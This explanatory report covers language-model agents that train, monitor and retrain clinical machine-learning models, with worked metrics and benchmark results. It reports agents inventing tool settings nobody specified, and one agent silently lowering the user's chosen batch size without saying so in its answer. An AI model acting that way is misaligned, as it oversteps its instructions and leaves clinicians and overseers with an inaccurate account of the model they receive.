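# Language-model agents that build and retrain clinical machine-learning models: reliability, oversight and failures

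## What are these systems, and what work do they take over?

A clinical model is a machine-learning model that predicts or classifies something about a patient, such as whether a chest radiograph shows pneumonia or how likely someone with heart failure is to die during follow-up. Data scientists and engineers normally build such models by writing programs. Since 2025 several research groups have published systems in which a large language model, the type of software behind ChatGPT, does much of this work in response to a typed request. The user states which files to use and what to predict. The language model then starts the training software, reads the results and decides what to do next. In some systems it also checks the finished model later and retrains it when performance has fallen. Most of the evidence about these systems comes from their developers' tests on research datasets.

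### How people normally make a clinical model

*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which clinicians specify the problem and the intended use, and engineers decide on data preparation, model design, training and evaluation.

Building a pneumonia model starts with choosing patients, for instance every adult who had a chest radiograph in one emergency department over three years. The clinical team sets the criteria and a data manager extracts the images. Each image then needs a label, the answer the model will learn to reproduce. Radiologists may reread every image, or the team may take the labels from the written reports, which is cheaper but less reliable.

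An engineer next divides the cases into three sets. The model learns from the training set, and the engineer uses the validation set to compare versions during development. The test set is held back until the end to estimate how the model performs on cases that played no part in the work. If information from the test cases reaches the model earlier, a fault known as data leakage, the final score is too high. One precaution is to keep all images of a patient in the same set, since two radiographs of the same chest look alike. Zhao and colleagues split by patient wherever the dataset had patient identifiers.

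Training is a long computation in which a program feeds labelled images to the model and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, to reduce the error. The engineer must choose many settings beforehand, including the image size, the design of the network, the number of images in each batch and the number of passes through the data (epochs). Usually the engineer trains several variants, keeps the one with the best validation score and evaluates it on the test set.

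If the result is good enough, hospital IT staff or a vendor connect the model to the image archive or the patient record. Conditions then change, for example when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see older patients, and the incoming data no longer resemble the training data (distribution shift). Someone, often the vendor or a hospital informatics team, has to collect recent labelled cases (a monitoring set) and measure the model's performance again. If the score has dropped, engineers usually retrain the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on newer data.

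Few clinicians can do all of this themselves. The pipeline often exceeds the expertise of a single radiologist, according to *Decoding Radiomics*, a guide to machine learning on measurements taken from medical images. Clinicians can work with engineers, but Zhao and colleagues point out that this involves repeated rounds of discussion and still may not produce the model the clinician had in mind.

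### How to read the scores

Suppose that a test set holds 1,000 chest radiographs, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia, and that the model flags 120 images. A confusion matrix sorts the outcomes:

| | Pneumonia present | Pneumonia absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the image | 80 true positives | 40 false positives |
| Model does not flag it | 20 false negatives | 860 true negatives |

- **Recall**, or sensitivity, is the share of sick patients that the model finds: 80/100 = 0.80. Its counterpart for healthy patients is specificity, here 860/900 = 0.96.
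- **Precision** is the share of flagged images that really show pneumonia: 80/120 = 0.67.
- **F1** combines the two as their harmonic mean: 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) = 0.73.

Accuracy, the share of all images classified correctly, is 94% in this example, but even a program that never flagged anything would reach 90%. In studies with several classes, researchers often calculate recall, precision and F1 for each class and take the plain average (the macro-average), so that a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

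All these figures depend on a cut-off, since most models produce a score between 0 and 1 and someone has to choose the score at which a case counts as pneumonia. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (**AUROC**, or AUC) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. The example contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.90 would mean that the model ranks the equivalent of 81,000 correctly. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. A model with a high AUROC can still perform badly at the cut-off in use.

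**Dice** applies to segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or tumour. It is twice the area two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. If the radiologist's outline covers 100 pixels, the model's covers 120 and they share 80, Dice is 160/220 = 0.73. The formula is the same as for F1, but it counts pixels instead of patients.

### Agents and tools

A language model by itself only produces text. To make it act, developers place it in a loop and connect it to other software. *Agentic systems in radiology* (Tzanis, Adams and colleagues, 2025) divides such an agent into a language model, which does the reasoning, and a set of tools, which it uses to affect anything outside the conversation. In each loop, the agent interprets the request and makes a plan, takes one action, such as starting a program, and reads the result. If the job is unfinished, it revises the plan and acts again.

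A tool is a fixed piece of software, such as a training script, with a written description and a list of the values it needs (its arguments). The language model's standing instructions, called the system prompt, list the available tools and how to call them. In larger systems, a master agent reads the user's request and assigns parts of it to specialised agents, each with a few tools.

This report covers agent systems that create, change, test or monitor clinical models. Many other medical agents never build a model. *LesionAgent* (2026), for example, tracks tumours across successive CT scans by running existing imaging models with frozen weights.

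### Point-and-click platforms

Clinicians could train models without programming before agents existed. AuntMinnie's *ACR releases AI-LAB platform for AI development* reported that the American College of Radiology offered its members' departments a free platform for developing models with their own data. *AutoRadiomics* let users run the standard steps, from image processing and feature selection to training and evaluation, through a web page.

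*No-code machine learning in radiology* (Elton, Dasegowda and colleagues, 2024) described a platform at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, that lets clinicians train their own models. In its first trial, researchers labelled 4,135 collarbone radiographs from 2,039 patients. The software split the data, trained a model until the validation error stopped improving, and then scored it. The model detected fractures with 90% sensitivity, 87% specificity and an AUROC of 0.95.

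On a platform of this kind, the programmers who wrote it make the technical decisions instead of the user. The platform uses no language model and follows the same procedure for every user. But it is inflexible, because conventional automated tools search only among settings that their makers foresaw.

### Agents with fixed tools

In these systems, a language model replaces the buttons by selecting a tool and filling in its arguments, but it cannot rewrite the training script. An early example is *mAIstro* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025), an open-source system from the University of Crete with a master agent, eight specialised agents and 16 tools. Three agents prepare data: one summarises tables, one ranks the most informative variables and one extracts numerical features from scans. Two outline structures, either with a ready-made organ segmenter or by training a new model in nnU-Net, a widely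 used segmentation program. Of the other three, two train classifiers and regression models on tables, and one trains image classifiers. The master agent passes a request for a pneumonia classifier to the image agent, which has separate training and prediction tools for each of three families of neural network.

The developers tried the system on 16 public datasets and repeated every request with 12 language models. A task counted as a success if the master agent picked the right agent and that agent finished without help or critical errors. Six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, passed all eleven task types. Llama 3.1 8B passed two and Mistral 7B passed one. All twelve models are old by the standards of late 2026. More importantly, success meant only that the software ran to the end, so a poor clinical model would have passed.

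The models themselves varied with the data:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Breast tumour, benign or malignant (table) | accuracy 97.2%, AUROC 0.998 |
| Death in heart failure (table, 299 patients) | accuracy 73.2%, AUROC 0.762, recall 67.6% |
| Blood cell type (image) | accuracy 98.9%, macro recall 0.990 |
| Skin disease, seven classes (image) | accuracy 79.6%, macro recall 0.611 |
| Pneumonia (image, InceptionV3 network) | accuracy 80.1%, macro recall 0.743, AUROC 0.938 |
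| Whole brain tumour (segmentation) | Dice 0.957 |
| Kidney tumour (segmentation) | Dice 0.738 |

The heart-failure recall had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so the estimate is very imprecise. The pneumonia result shows why a single score is not enough. Its AUROC was high, at 0.938, but a macro recall of 0.743 over two classes means that the model misclassified more than a quarter of the images in at least one class. The segmentation request was to train nnU-Net on "fold all", an option that uses every case in the dataset folder, so the Dice scores are a fair test only if the validation scans were outside that folder.

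In the most realistic trial, on breast MRI data, the system picked the 20 variables that best predicted whether a tumour would disappear after drug treatment, then trained a classifier on them. The classifier's accuracy was 67.2%. Even this may be too high, because the variables seem to have been chosen using data from the same patients later used to test the model.

The prompts, which the developers published in full, show how much the user still had to know. One names the network (ResNet-18), the number of classes, a batch size of 64 and 60 epochs, and gives separate folders for training, validation and test images. Whoever wrote it had already obtained the labels, split the data and chosen the model, leaving the language model to find the right tool and copy the settings into the right fields. Other prompts ask only for a classifier that predicts a named column of a table. Tzanis and Klontzas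 acknowledge that the agents' reasoning is sensitive to how the user phrases a request.

Agents sometimes invent settings instead of copying them from the request. In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (November 2026) tested nine language models that can run on a hospital's own hardware, each with and without extended reasoning, on requests to 157 imaging and biomedical tools. Depending on the model and mode, between 5.5% and 19.7% of the calls contained at least one invented value. Most of these values were for things the user had never stated, such as training settings, file paths and options. When a request left out a required value, the most accurate of these agents made one up in 27.6% of cases. Some invented values are presumably harmless, such as a sensible number of epochs, but others could send the wrong data into training. Either way, the agent makes a choice that nobody decided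 to give it.

Their remedy replaces text generation with multiple-choice questions. Ordinary code builds the questions from each tool's argument list, drawing the options from the request and the tool's description, and a model picks among them. If a required value is missing, the system asks the user for it. None of the 10,888 calls made this way contained an invented value, though the model still made some wrong choices. The best version got 93.9% of requests entirely right, compared with 91.3% for the best conventional agent. The experiment scored only the tool calls, not any clinical models that might result from them, and it included no cloud-based language models.

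*ReclAIm* (2025) extends the fixed-tool design to monitoring and fine-tuning. *A co-evolving agentic AI system for medical imaging analysis* (2025) describes TissueLab, which differs somewhat from the other systems. Its agent arranges the analysis, and the system uses clinicians' corrections and annotations to train small classifiers on top of large imaging models that do not change.

### Agents that write their own code

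In the third design, a coding agent writes the training program itself instead of using a fixed menu. It then runs the program, repairs it and tries again, so the procedure can differ with every request.

*Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes AMID, a system that builds medical imaging models from a dataset and a task definition stating the desired output and the metric. Agents first profile the data, including image spacing, class balance, missing cases and the risk of leakage between images of the same patient. They use this profile to propose several approaches, each with a hypothesis, the software it needs, an approximate training budget and the ways it is likely to fail. Worker agents try these approaches in parallel and then concentrate on the promising ones. Because workers may not certify their own evidence,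 a separate reviewer checks the validation procedure, the metric calculation and the prediction files before a result counts. The user receives code, weights, predictions, scores and an audit trail.

The prototype of Zhao and colleagues uses a single agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, and starts a step earlier, with a clinician's plain-language request. The agent turns the request into a written specification, including the metric that will decide which model version is better. If the clinician asks "not to miss a single case" of melanoma, for example, the agent proposes a number to express that goal. The clinician can check and correct the specification.

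The table sets out who or what usually makes each decision.

| Decision | Point-and-click platform | Agent with fixed tools | Agent that writes code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical question, patients, labels | Person | Person | Person |
| Split into training, validation and test sets | Platform | Person or tool | Language model, within rules set by the developers or the dataset |
| Type of model | Platform, or person from a menu | Person, or language model from the available tools | Language model |
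| Training settings | Platform | Person, tool defaults or language model | Language model |
| Metric that defines success | Platform | Tool | Task definition, or language model's reading of the request |
| Which version to keep | Platform's rule | Tool's rule | Validation score; in AMID, also a reviewer agent |

Agents may take over some of the work in even the first row. *nnInteractive Agent* (2026) equips general-purpose agents to outline structures on 3D scans, which is how many segmentation labels are made. When told where the target was, the agent guided the segmentation software nearly as well as a simulated user with access to the correct answer.

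### How far the systems have got by late 2026

Systems in which a language model trains clinical models are still research prototypes, and their developers mostly present them that way. Liu and colleagues call their work a preliminary technical report. *ReclAIm* describes its experiments as primarily a demonstration that the workflow works. The six clinicians who tried Zhao and colleagues' prototype wanted extensive external testing before any clinical use. Medical agents in general are at a similar stage. Ardic's November 2026 review found mostly technical validation and proof-of-concept work, with relatively few prospective evaluations in routine care.

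Hospitals also have platforms on which clinicians make their own AI tools, but these tools are usually not newly trained clinical models, though the publicity can sound similar. Leiphone's *在南方医院，临床医生开始「造」AI工具* ("At Nanfang Hospital, clinicians begin to make AI tools") reported in September 2026 that doctors at the hospital, in China, had been using a no-code platform based on Huawei technology since April. A kidney specialist with no programming background and her team took ten days to build a prototype that works through the diagnosis of a rare and dangerous clotting disorder. They described the diagnostic steps in words and uploaded reference material. When a doctor corrects the system, experts review the correction before it enters a knowledge base. The article describes no training on labelled patient data, so the doctors have not made a clinical model whose recall could be measured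 on a test set.

The largest commercial announcement also concerns workflow assembly. Epic, which has 43.7% of the acute-care market for electronic health records, is rolling out Agent Factory, a no-code platform for building, running and monitoring agents. Early adopters already have it, and wide release is due in 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). One health system used it to make an agent that summarises requests for patient transfers. Customers assemble workflows in a visual builder and add local policies and knowledge bases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents* (2026). Epic built its predictive model, Curiosity, centrally from its customers' pooled records. Curiosity forecasts outcomes such as readmission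 and stroke, and twenty organisations are validating it. Training courses also teach workflow assembly. For example, the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine's *Live Virtual Lab* (2026) teaches participants to build no-code agent workflows for imaging, clinical operations, research and education.

Actual model training is also commercially available, in a form closer to the older platforms. In 2025 HOPPR released a chest radiography model that partners can fine-tune on their own images to detect a chosen finding, and the imaging company DeepHealth was its first commercial customer, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Releases New Chest Radiography Model* (2025). HOPPR's development platform covers annotation, fine-tuning, validation and version control, and keeps a record of each model update (Imaging Technology News, 2026). HOPPR offers the fine-tuning to developers through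 a programming interface. An agent could in principle call this interface as a tool, so a commercial product could work the way the prototypes do with little new engineering.

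## How does a typed request become a trained and retrained model?

*ReclAIm* describes a system that trains an image classifier, scores it again on a monitoring set and fine-tunes it if the scores have fallen. Tzanis and Klontzas, who also developed mAIstro, first posted the paper in October 2025 and have since revised it. They published their tool documentation and 59 of their test prompts, so a reader can trace a request through the system and see which choices the language model makes and which ordinary code handles.

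### Four agents and a loop

ReclAIm has a master agent and three specialised agents. The image classification agent trains models and runs them on new images, the performance comparison agent compares two sets of scores, and the fine-tuning agent retrains an existing model. All four use GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, for reasoning, so they differ only in their instructions and tools. The developers expected several narrow agents to choose the wrong tool less often than a single agent with every tool, but they did not test this.

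They built the system on smolagents, an open-source library from the company Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Agents* guide, the library copies each specialised agent's name and description into the master agent's system prompt. The master agent reads these descriptions and picks a specialist much as it would pick a tool. Each agent's loop then runs as follows:

1. The library sends GPT-4.1 the request, the agent's system prompt and the contents of its memory.
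2. GPT-4.1 writes some reasoning, followed by a few lines of Python that call a tool.
3. The library runs the Python. The tool does its work and returns a structured record with a status, the results and the locations of any saved files.
4. The library adds the record to the conversation. GPT-4.1 then either gives a final answer or starts another round.

If a tool crashes, GPT-4.1 receives the error message, tries to identify the cause and writes corrected code. An agent stops by default after 20 steps if it has not given a final answer, according to Hugging Face's *Agents* reference pages.

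The memory is a list of text entries containing the system prompt, the task, and each action with its result. It lets a user refer to a model from an earlier request. The library sends this stored text to GPT-4.1 again with each new request, and GPT-4.1 itself does not change between requests. Images and training stay on the local computer. Only text goes to OpenAI, including whatever the tools return, such as scores and file locations.

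The library also offers a stricter design, in which the language model fills in a form and the library validates each value before anything runs. Hugging Face describes agents that write Python as more flexible but less predictable, and recommends the form for simple tools and for agents that act as dispatchers. ReclAIm uses Python throughout, even though its master agent is essentially a dispatcher. By default, the library limits the possible damage by letting the Python call only the supplied tools and a short list of safe functions, but the language model can still combine tools in ways nobody specified in advance.

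### Training the first model

One published prompt is a request for a model that recognises cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on chest radiographs. It specifies the InceptionV3 network, a data folder and an output folder. Training is limited to 20 epochs, with a batch size of 8 and an early stopping patience of 4, which means training ends after four epochs without improvement. The prompt also specifies "heavy data augmentation", meaning random changes to the training images that make them more varied.

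The master agent recognises a training job and passes it to the image classification agent, which selects one of six training tools and writes the call. The call must include the data folder, the output folder and the number of classes. The tool has defaults for everything else, such as 10 epochs, a batch size of 16 and "basic" augmentation. This prompt specifies almost everything, so the language model mainly has to match phrases to arguments. With a vaguer prompt, it would have to choose the network and could change any default.

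Fixed code then loads the images, trains the network, checks validation accuracy after each epoch and keeps the best version. It scores that version on the test set and saves the results. If the data folder contains no validation set, the code uses a fifth of the training images as one. If one class has more than twice as many images as another, the code logs a warning but corrects the imbalance only if the agent has switched that option on.

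Some of the settings hidden in the code would matter to a radiologist. The user typed one word to choose the augmentation, and its meaning appears only in the tool documentation. "Heavy" augmentation flips half of the images left to right, turns 30% of them upside down, and sometimes blurs them or erases a patch. Even "basic" augmentation includes the left-right flip, which moves the heart to the wrong side of the chest. This may do little harm in a model that judges heart size, but it could matter for a finding where the side is important.

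### Checking and fine-tuning it

After a second prompt, the system runs the saved model on the monitoring set. The language model supplies the file locations, and fixed code classifies the images and scores the results against a file of correct labels.

The third prompt asks whether performance has degraded and, if so, requests fine-tuning. For every metric, overall and for each class, the comparison tool calculates the relative change:

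change = (monitoring score − test score) / test score × 100%

If any metric has dropped by at least 5%, the tool returns a "significant decline" status and recommends fine-tuning. In the documentation's example, accuracy falls from 0.9763 to 0.8509, a relative drop of 12.84%. The 5% rule led to fine-tuning for 8 of the 18 models in the developers' experiments.

The rule is fixed code, but the language model controls how the system applies it. The 5% threshold is an optional argument, so an agent could pass a different number. None of the 59 published prompts includes a threshold; they refer only to a significant decline. The recommendation takes effect only if GPT-4.1 reads it and calls the fine-tuning agent. A user can also request fine-tuning when nothing has declined, and the system can stop after the comparison to wait for the user's decision.

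The fine-tuning tool offers four strategies:

- **Full** fine-tuning updates every weight in the network. It adapts the most and carries the highest risk of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities.
- **Head-only** fine-tuning updates just the final layer, which turns the image features into a diagnosis.
- **Partial** fine-tuning, the default, freezes the early layers and trains the later ones.
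- **Gradual unfreezing** starts with most layers frozen and releases them during training.

The cardiomegaly prompt specifies fine-tuning only the head. Of the 59 prompts, 18 could start fine-tuning, and nine of those name a strategy. For the other nine, the language model either picks a strategy or keeps the default. Fixed code then trains the clinical model and saves the result as a new file, keeping the old version. To find out whether fine-tuning helped, the user asks the system to score the new model on the same monitoring set and compare the results with the original test scores.

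### The penalty for moving away from the old weights

To reduce catastrophic forgetting, ReclAIm adds a second term to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

L_total = L_task + λ Σᵢ ‖θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ‖₂

- **L_total** is the quantity that fine-tuning minimises.
- **L_task** is the ordinary training loss, which measures errors on the new images. It is normally the cross-entropy: for each image, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
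- **θ** (theta) stands for the model's current weights and **θ₀** for its weights before fine-tuning.
- **i** counts through the groups of weights, most likely one group for each set of connections in the network. **Σᵢ** means that the code adds up the results for all groups.
- **‖ ‖₂** is the ordinary straight-line distance: square each difference, add the squares and take the square root.
- **λ** (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. At zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning. At a very high value, the model hardly changes.

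Suppose a group contains two weights, and fine-tuning moves them from 0.50 and −0.20 to 0.53 and −0.16. The differences are 0.03 and 0.04, so the distance is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. With λ = 0.1, this group adds 0.005 to the loss. The change is worthwhile only if it reduces the errors on the new images by more than 0.005.

If one class is rare, the agent can have the tool weight L_task by class. Each class gets the weight n / (k × nᵢ), where n is the number of images, k the number of classes and nᵢ the number of images in that class. If 100 of 1,000 images show pneumonia and the rest are healthy, an error on a pneumonia image has a weight of 5 and an error on a healthy one has a weight of 0.56.

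The penalty requires the old weights but not the old training images, which helps a hospital that has bought a model and has no access to the vendor's data. However, the formula treats every weight alike, although small changes in a few weights can greatly alter a model's predictions. Elastic Weight Consolidation, one of the methods that inspired the penalty, protects the most important weights more strongly. It also squares the differences, as does L2-SP, the other method the developers cite. ReclAIm's formula doesn't, which may be a slip in notation. If the code also omits the square, the penalty pulls each group of weights back with the same force however far it has moved.

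The value of λ is also unclear. The documentation lists the fine-tuning tool's arguments, which include learning rates and the number of frozen layers but not λ. It is presumably a constant in the code that neither the user nor the language model can set. *ReclAIm* does not directly test for catastrophic forgetting, so there is no evidence yet that the penalty prevents it.

### What the prompt tests measured

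The developers checked the system's behaviour by reading execution traces, which they recorded with the logging standard OpenTelemetry. A trace shows which agent acted, which tool it called, the arguments it passed and the result it received. Such records are necessary because agent workflows are "unpredictable by design", according to Hugging Face's *Inspecting runs with OpenTelemetry*, which also warns that it is hard to confirm that a run went properly.

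Producing the main results took 73 prompts. The developers then wrote 59 more with varied wording: 18 to train models, 20 to run them, and 21 to compare scores or fine-tune. They reported no failures. They also ran 12 of the new prompts five times each, because GPT-4.1 chooses its words partly at random and can respond differently to the same request. In all 60 runs, the system interpreted the request correctly, chose the right agent and tool, and filled in the arguments as the user had specified.

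These criteria cover whether the agent followed the request, not whether the choices were medically or statistically sound. An agent that did exactly as told would pass even if the user asked for far too few epochs, or for a comparison between two sets containing the same patients.

Zero failures in 59 attempts is also consistent with a fairly high failure rate. If the system fails on a share p of all requests, the chance of 59 successes in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁹, which falls to 5% when p is 0.0495. The test can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 5%. A system that failed once in every 50 requests would still have a 30% chance of succeeding on all 59.

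A complete cycle of training and retraining takes several requests. For one lung-nodule model, the developers used five: train, run, compare (and fine-tune if necessary), run again, and compare again. If each request had an independent 5% chance of failing, about 23% of these cycles would contain at least one failure.

Even the 5% limit requires the 59 prompts to be a random sample of what users would type, which they are not. The tools' developers also wrote the prompts, which cover five datasets and reuse a few templates, so success on one prompt makes success on the next less informative. The repeated runs add little because they introduce no new wording. For any single prompt, five successes in five runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The 73 earlier prompts are even weaker evidence because they are the ones that produced the published results, and such a count would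 naturally leave out any wording that failed and was replaced.

At least two of the 59 prompts could not have worked exactly as written. Both concern batch normalisation layers, which rescale values inside a network. A saved model normally runs only if it is loaded with the same batch normalisation setting it was trained with. One cardiomegaly prompt contains instructions to enable batch normalisation and, two sentences later, to disable it. A COVID-19 prompt enables it for a model whose training request never mentioned it, although the tool leaves it off by default. Neither prompt was counted as a failure. The agents may have ignored the faulty instruction, or tried it, received an error and corrected themselves. Either would be sensible, but success in this test did not always require following the request exactly.

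The same developers later found invented values in tool calls by locally run language models. This also makes a near-zero failure rate doubtful in general, although the later test used different language models and far more tools.

### Who would write such prompts?

The prompts in *ReclAIm*, like mAIstro's, read like an engineer's settings file in full sentences, although *ReclAIm* presents the typed interface as a way to make model maintenance accessible. They include instructions such as "Train for 150 epochs with early stopping patience set to 10" and "Handle class imbalance using a weighted cross entropy loss function". Another prompt calls for "auxiliary logits", which are extra outputs partway through the InceptionV3 network that help during training. All 18 training prompts specify the network, the number of epochs, the number of classes and the folders, and ten also set the batch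 size.

A clinician without training in machine learning would be unlikely to write any of this. They might copy a colleague's template, but would then be relying on the colleague's settings. A more natural request would be "make a model that spots enlarged hearts, using the X-rays in this folder". ReclAIm has defaults, so it could probably carry out this request, but none of the 59 prompts tests one like it. Such a request would leave many more decisions to GPT-4.1, which could misjudge some of them.

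The prompts also supply much of the information that the system would otherwise have to remember. Most prompts for comparing scores include the full locations of the model, its configuration and both results files, so they hardly test whether the system's memory can carry this information from one request to the next.

When a prompt specifies this much, a short conventional script could call the same tools with the same values. The developers did not compare ReclAIm with such a script, so the benefit of the language model has not been measured. The benefit probably comes from handling incomplete requests and recovering from errors.

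### A repair that changes the experiment

The clearest example of recovery came when training failed because the graphics processor had run out of memory. The agent read the error message, identified the cause and restarted training with a smaller batch size, without changing the user's other settings. When that attempt also failed, it reduced the batch size further until training finished.

Many engineers would also reduce the batch size, but doing so affects what the model learns, because the program updates the weights after each batch. With 6,400 training images, a batch size of 64 gives 100 updates per epoch, and a batch size of 16 gives 400, each based on a noisier estimate of the error. Engineers often compensate by lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The agent apparently could not, since the documented arguments of the training tools do not include a learning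 rate. The documentation does mention gradient accumulation, which combines several small batches into one update, but a tool called again with a batch size of 16 presumably has no record that the user wanted 64.

The developers ran all their experiments on two computers, one with 32 GB of graphics memory and the other with 11 GB. Automatic repairs of this kind could cause the same request to produce different models on the two machines. They could also make comparisons between networks unfair, because the larger networks run out of memory first and would train with smaller batches than the others.

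Someone who knows to look can still find the change, because the batch size appears in both the saved configuration file and the trace. A safer design would have the agent report the change in its final answer or, if the user had set the batch size explicitly, ask before changing it.

### Time and tokens

The developers measured the average time for each step across the 18 models:

| Step | Average per model |
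|---|---|
| Training | 9.5 minutes |
| Running the model on the monitoring set | 17 seconds |
| Comparing the scores | 3.7 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, when triggered | 5.0 minutes |
| Running the fine-tuned model | 23 seconds |
| Comparing the scores again | 2.8 seconds |

The times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.7 minutes for training. They were short partly because the pneumonia and lung-nodule datasets contain images only 28 pixels across, whereas a hospital radiograph usually measures thousands of pixels. Full-size CT volumes would take much longer.

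The whole process used an average of 141,622 tokens per model. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is very roughly the length of a novel. Many of these tokens are probably repeated text, because the library resends the instructions and the growing conversation to GPT-4.1 at every step.

These figures exclude the work of labelling. The comparison takes under four seconds, but only once someone has supplied the correct diagnosis for every image in the monitoring set. *ReclAIm* acknowledges that hospitals often lack such labels or receive them late, and suggests another system to extract them from radiology reports.

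## How good are the models that agents build?

The prompt tests of mAIstro and ReclAIm mostly checked whether the agents chose the right tool and finished the job. Other studies of agent systems go further, but they use "success" to mean different things. Sometimes it means that training ended without an error and produced a model that makes predictions. Other times it means that the model scored well on test cases, or that it did as well as a model that specialists built for the same task.

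A model can meet one of these standards and miss another. The AMID system of Liu and colleagues slightly beat the best human entry at finding ten types of cell nucleus on pathology slides, but its F1 was only 0.28 because the rare cell types lower the average for every entry. It reached a Dice of 0.91 on outlining the aorta but still came just behind the human reference of 0.92. Nearly all this evidence comes from benchmarks on public datasets.

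### A 94% success rate

*M3Builder* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a 94.29% success rate for a system that divides the work among four agents. A Task Manager reads the request and picks a dataset from written descriptions. A Data Engineer writes a program to split the cases into training and test sets. A Module Architect writes the code that loads the images, and a Model Trainer chooses the settings, starts the training and repairs the code until it runs. The agents begin from code templates for four kinds of task, so the design falls between a fixed set of tools and free programming.

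The developers also assembled a benchmark, M3Bench, with 14 model-building tasks on public datasets. Three tasks are to build a model for organ segmentation, four for detecting abnormalities, four for diagnosis and three for writing reports on scans. The requests are short, and one of them, "build a model for covid-19/pneumonia classification from 3D chest CT images", is much closer to what a clinician might type than ReclAIm's prompts are. Each of seven language models attempted every task five times, with up to 100 tool calls per attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 66 of its 70 attempts, which gives the 94.29%. GPT-4o succeeded in 81%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 succeeded only three times each.

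An attempt counted as a success if the model trained and its test performance fell "within an acceptable range". The definition gives no numbers for that range, and the results are counts of passes and failures rather than Dice scores or accuracies, so a reader cannot tell whether the chest CT model was excellent or barely usable. The Model Trainer's instructions also describe its final goal as running the training script successfully. The 94% is therefore best read as the share of attempts that finished training and met an unspecified minimum level of performance.

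A second experiment supports the view that success on the benchmark depended mostly on recovering from crashes. Feng and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and ran every task twice. The full system succeeded in 23 of 28 runs. When the agents could no longer read error messages and repair their code, only 6 runs succeeded, and when a single agent did all the work, 11 did. Removing the instruction to reflect on their work before finishing reduced the number of successful runs by only one.

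### Twenty challenges against human teams

*ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) compared agents with people on 20 tasks from ten medical imaging competitions. The tasks included segmentation, detection, classification and image enhancement. For each task, the agent received a description, labelled training images, unlabelled test images, a sample of the required output and a scoring script. It had 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor to produce predictions without human help.

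The three agent frameworks all used GPT-5 but searched for solutions differently. AIDE writes a program and keeps improving the best version so far. ML-Master keeps track of several approaches and divides its time between promising and untried ones. In R&D-Agent, one part proposes ideas and another makes the code work.

To score an agent, Kenia and colleagues ranked it on each of a competition's metrics against the human teams, averaged the ranks and converted the result to a percentile:

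percentile = 1 − (mean rank − 1) / number of human teams

Against ten human teams, an agent that ranks first on every metric scores 100%, and one that ranks last on every metric scores 0%. A failed run also scores 0%. The mean percentiles over the 20 challenges were 12.15 for R&D-Agent, 9.05 for AIDE and 4.53 for ML-Master, and most individual results were 0.

These percentiles rank each agent against at most the ten best teams in each competition, so an agent at the 0th percentile might have beaten dozens of weaker entrants. Some poor models still reached fairly high percentiles. R&D-Agent reached the 58th percentile on one pancreatic tumour task with a Dice score of 0.28, compared with 0.53 for the human reference.

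The best of the three agents had a raw Dice score of 0.04 on stroke lesions, against 0.79 for the human reference, and 0.02 on the aorta, against 0.92. A Dice score that low means the model's outline barely overlaps the correct structure. The agents often overlooked nnU-Net, which mAIstro uses for segmentation, and typically used only 10% to 20% of the graphics memory.

Knowing the winning method was clearly not enough for the agents to carry it out. Kenia and colleagues gave three agents the winning teams' written reports on a different set of tasks, the medical part of an older benchmark called MLE-Bench. The reports described the methods but did not include the full code. Ten tasks had a report, which gave 30 pairs of results with and without it. Scores were better with the report in 9 pairs, worse in 16 and unchanged in 5. Each pair compares single scores, so some of the changes may be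 chance, but no agent that had a report reached the human score.

More time did not reliably help either. On four of the 20 challenges, the developers extended the limit to 72 hours. R&D-Agent's mean percentile on those four rose from 25 to about 33 and ML-Master's from 0 to 14.5, but AIDE's fell from 16.5 to about 6.

Changing the language model made a larger difference on some tasks. On stroke lesion segmentation, ML-Master scored a Dice of 0.00 with GPT-5, 0.46 with Gemini and 0.65 with Claude. Kenia and colleagues treated this as secondary, since even 0.65 reached only the 25th percentile. But switching from GPT-5 to Claude turned a useless model into one that found much of the damaged tissue, and this was an early sign that the results would soon be out of date.

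### The same challenges in 2026

By July 2026, AMID had produced far better results on the same 20 challenges. It ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, with the same 24 hours and a smaller graphics processor.

AMID's planning stage addresses the failure to pick suitable methods. It matches each proposed approach, or "method lane", to features of the data. Thin blood vessels in a 3D scan, for example, suggest training on small patches of the scan and correcting for the spacing between slices. The planner starts with a library that includes nnU-Net and searches a registry of medical imaging models. It checks that workers can obtain and run each method it proposes, because many published methods are missing code or weights.

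The search moves from exploration to exploitation once the main lanes have had enough valid attempts and have stopped improving. A manager then ranks the lanes and promotes the best. Some workers tune the leading model, and others may develop a close rival. A third group repairs attempts that scored well but broke a rule, and the rest prepare the final files.

AMID's reviewer agent must approve each attempt before it is ranked. The reviewer examines a frozen copy of the worker's code outside the worker's session. It checks the validation procedure, the metric and the prediction files. It also checks that the attempt does not duplicate an earlier submission, that the required logs or saved models exist, and that the score can be traced to the code.

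An attempt that fails the gate stays on record for diagnosis, but it cannot influence which lane is selected. The gate matters during the search as well as at the end, because without it, one inflated score from a faulty data split could cause all the remaining computing time to go to the wrong method.

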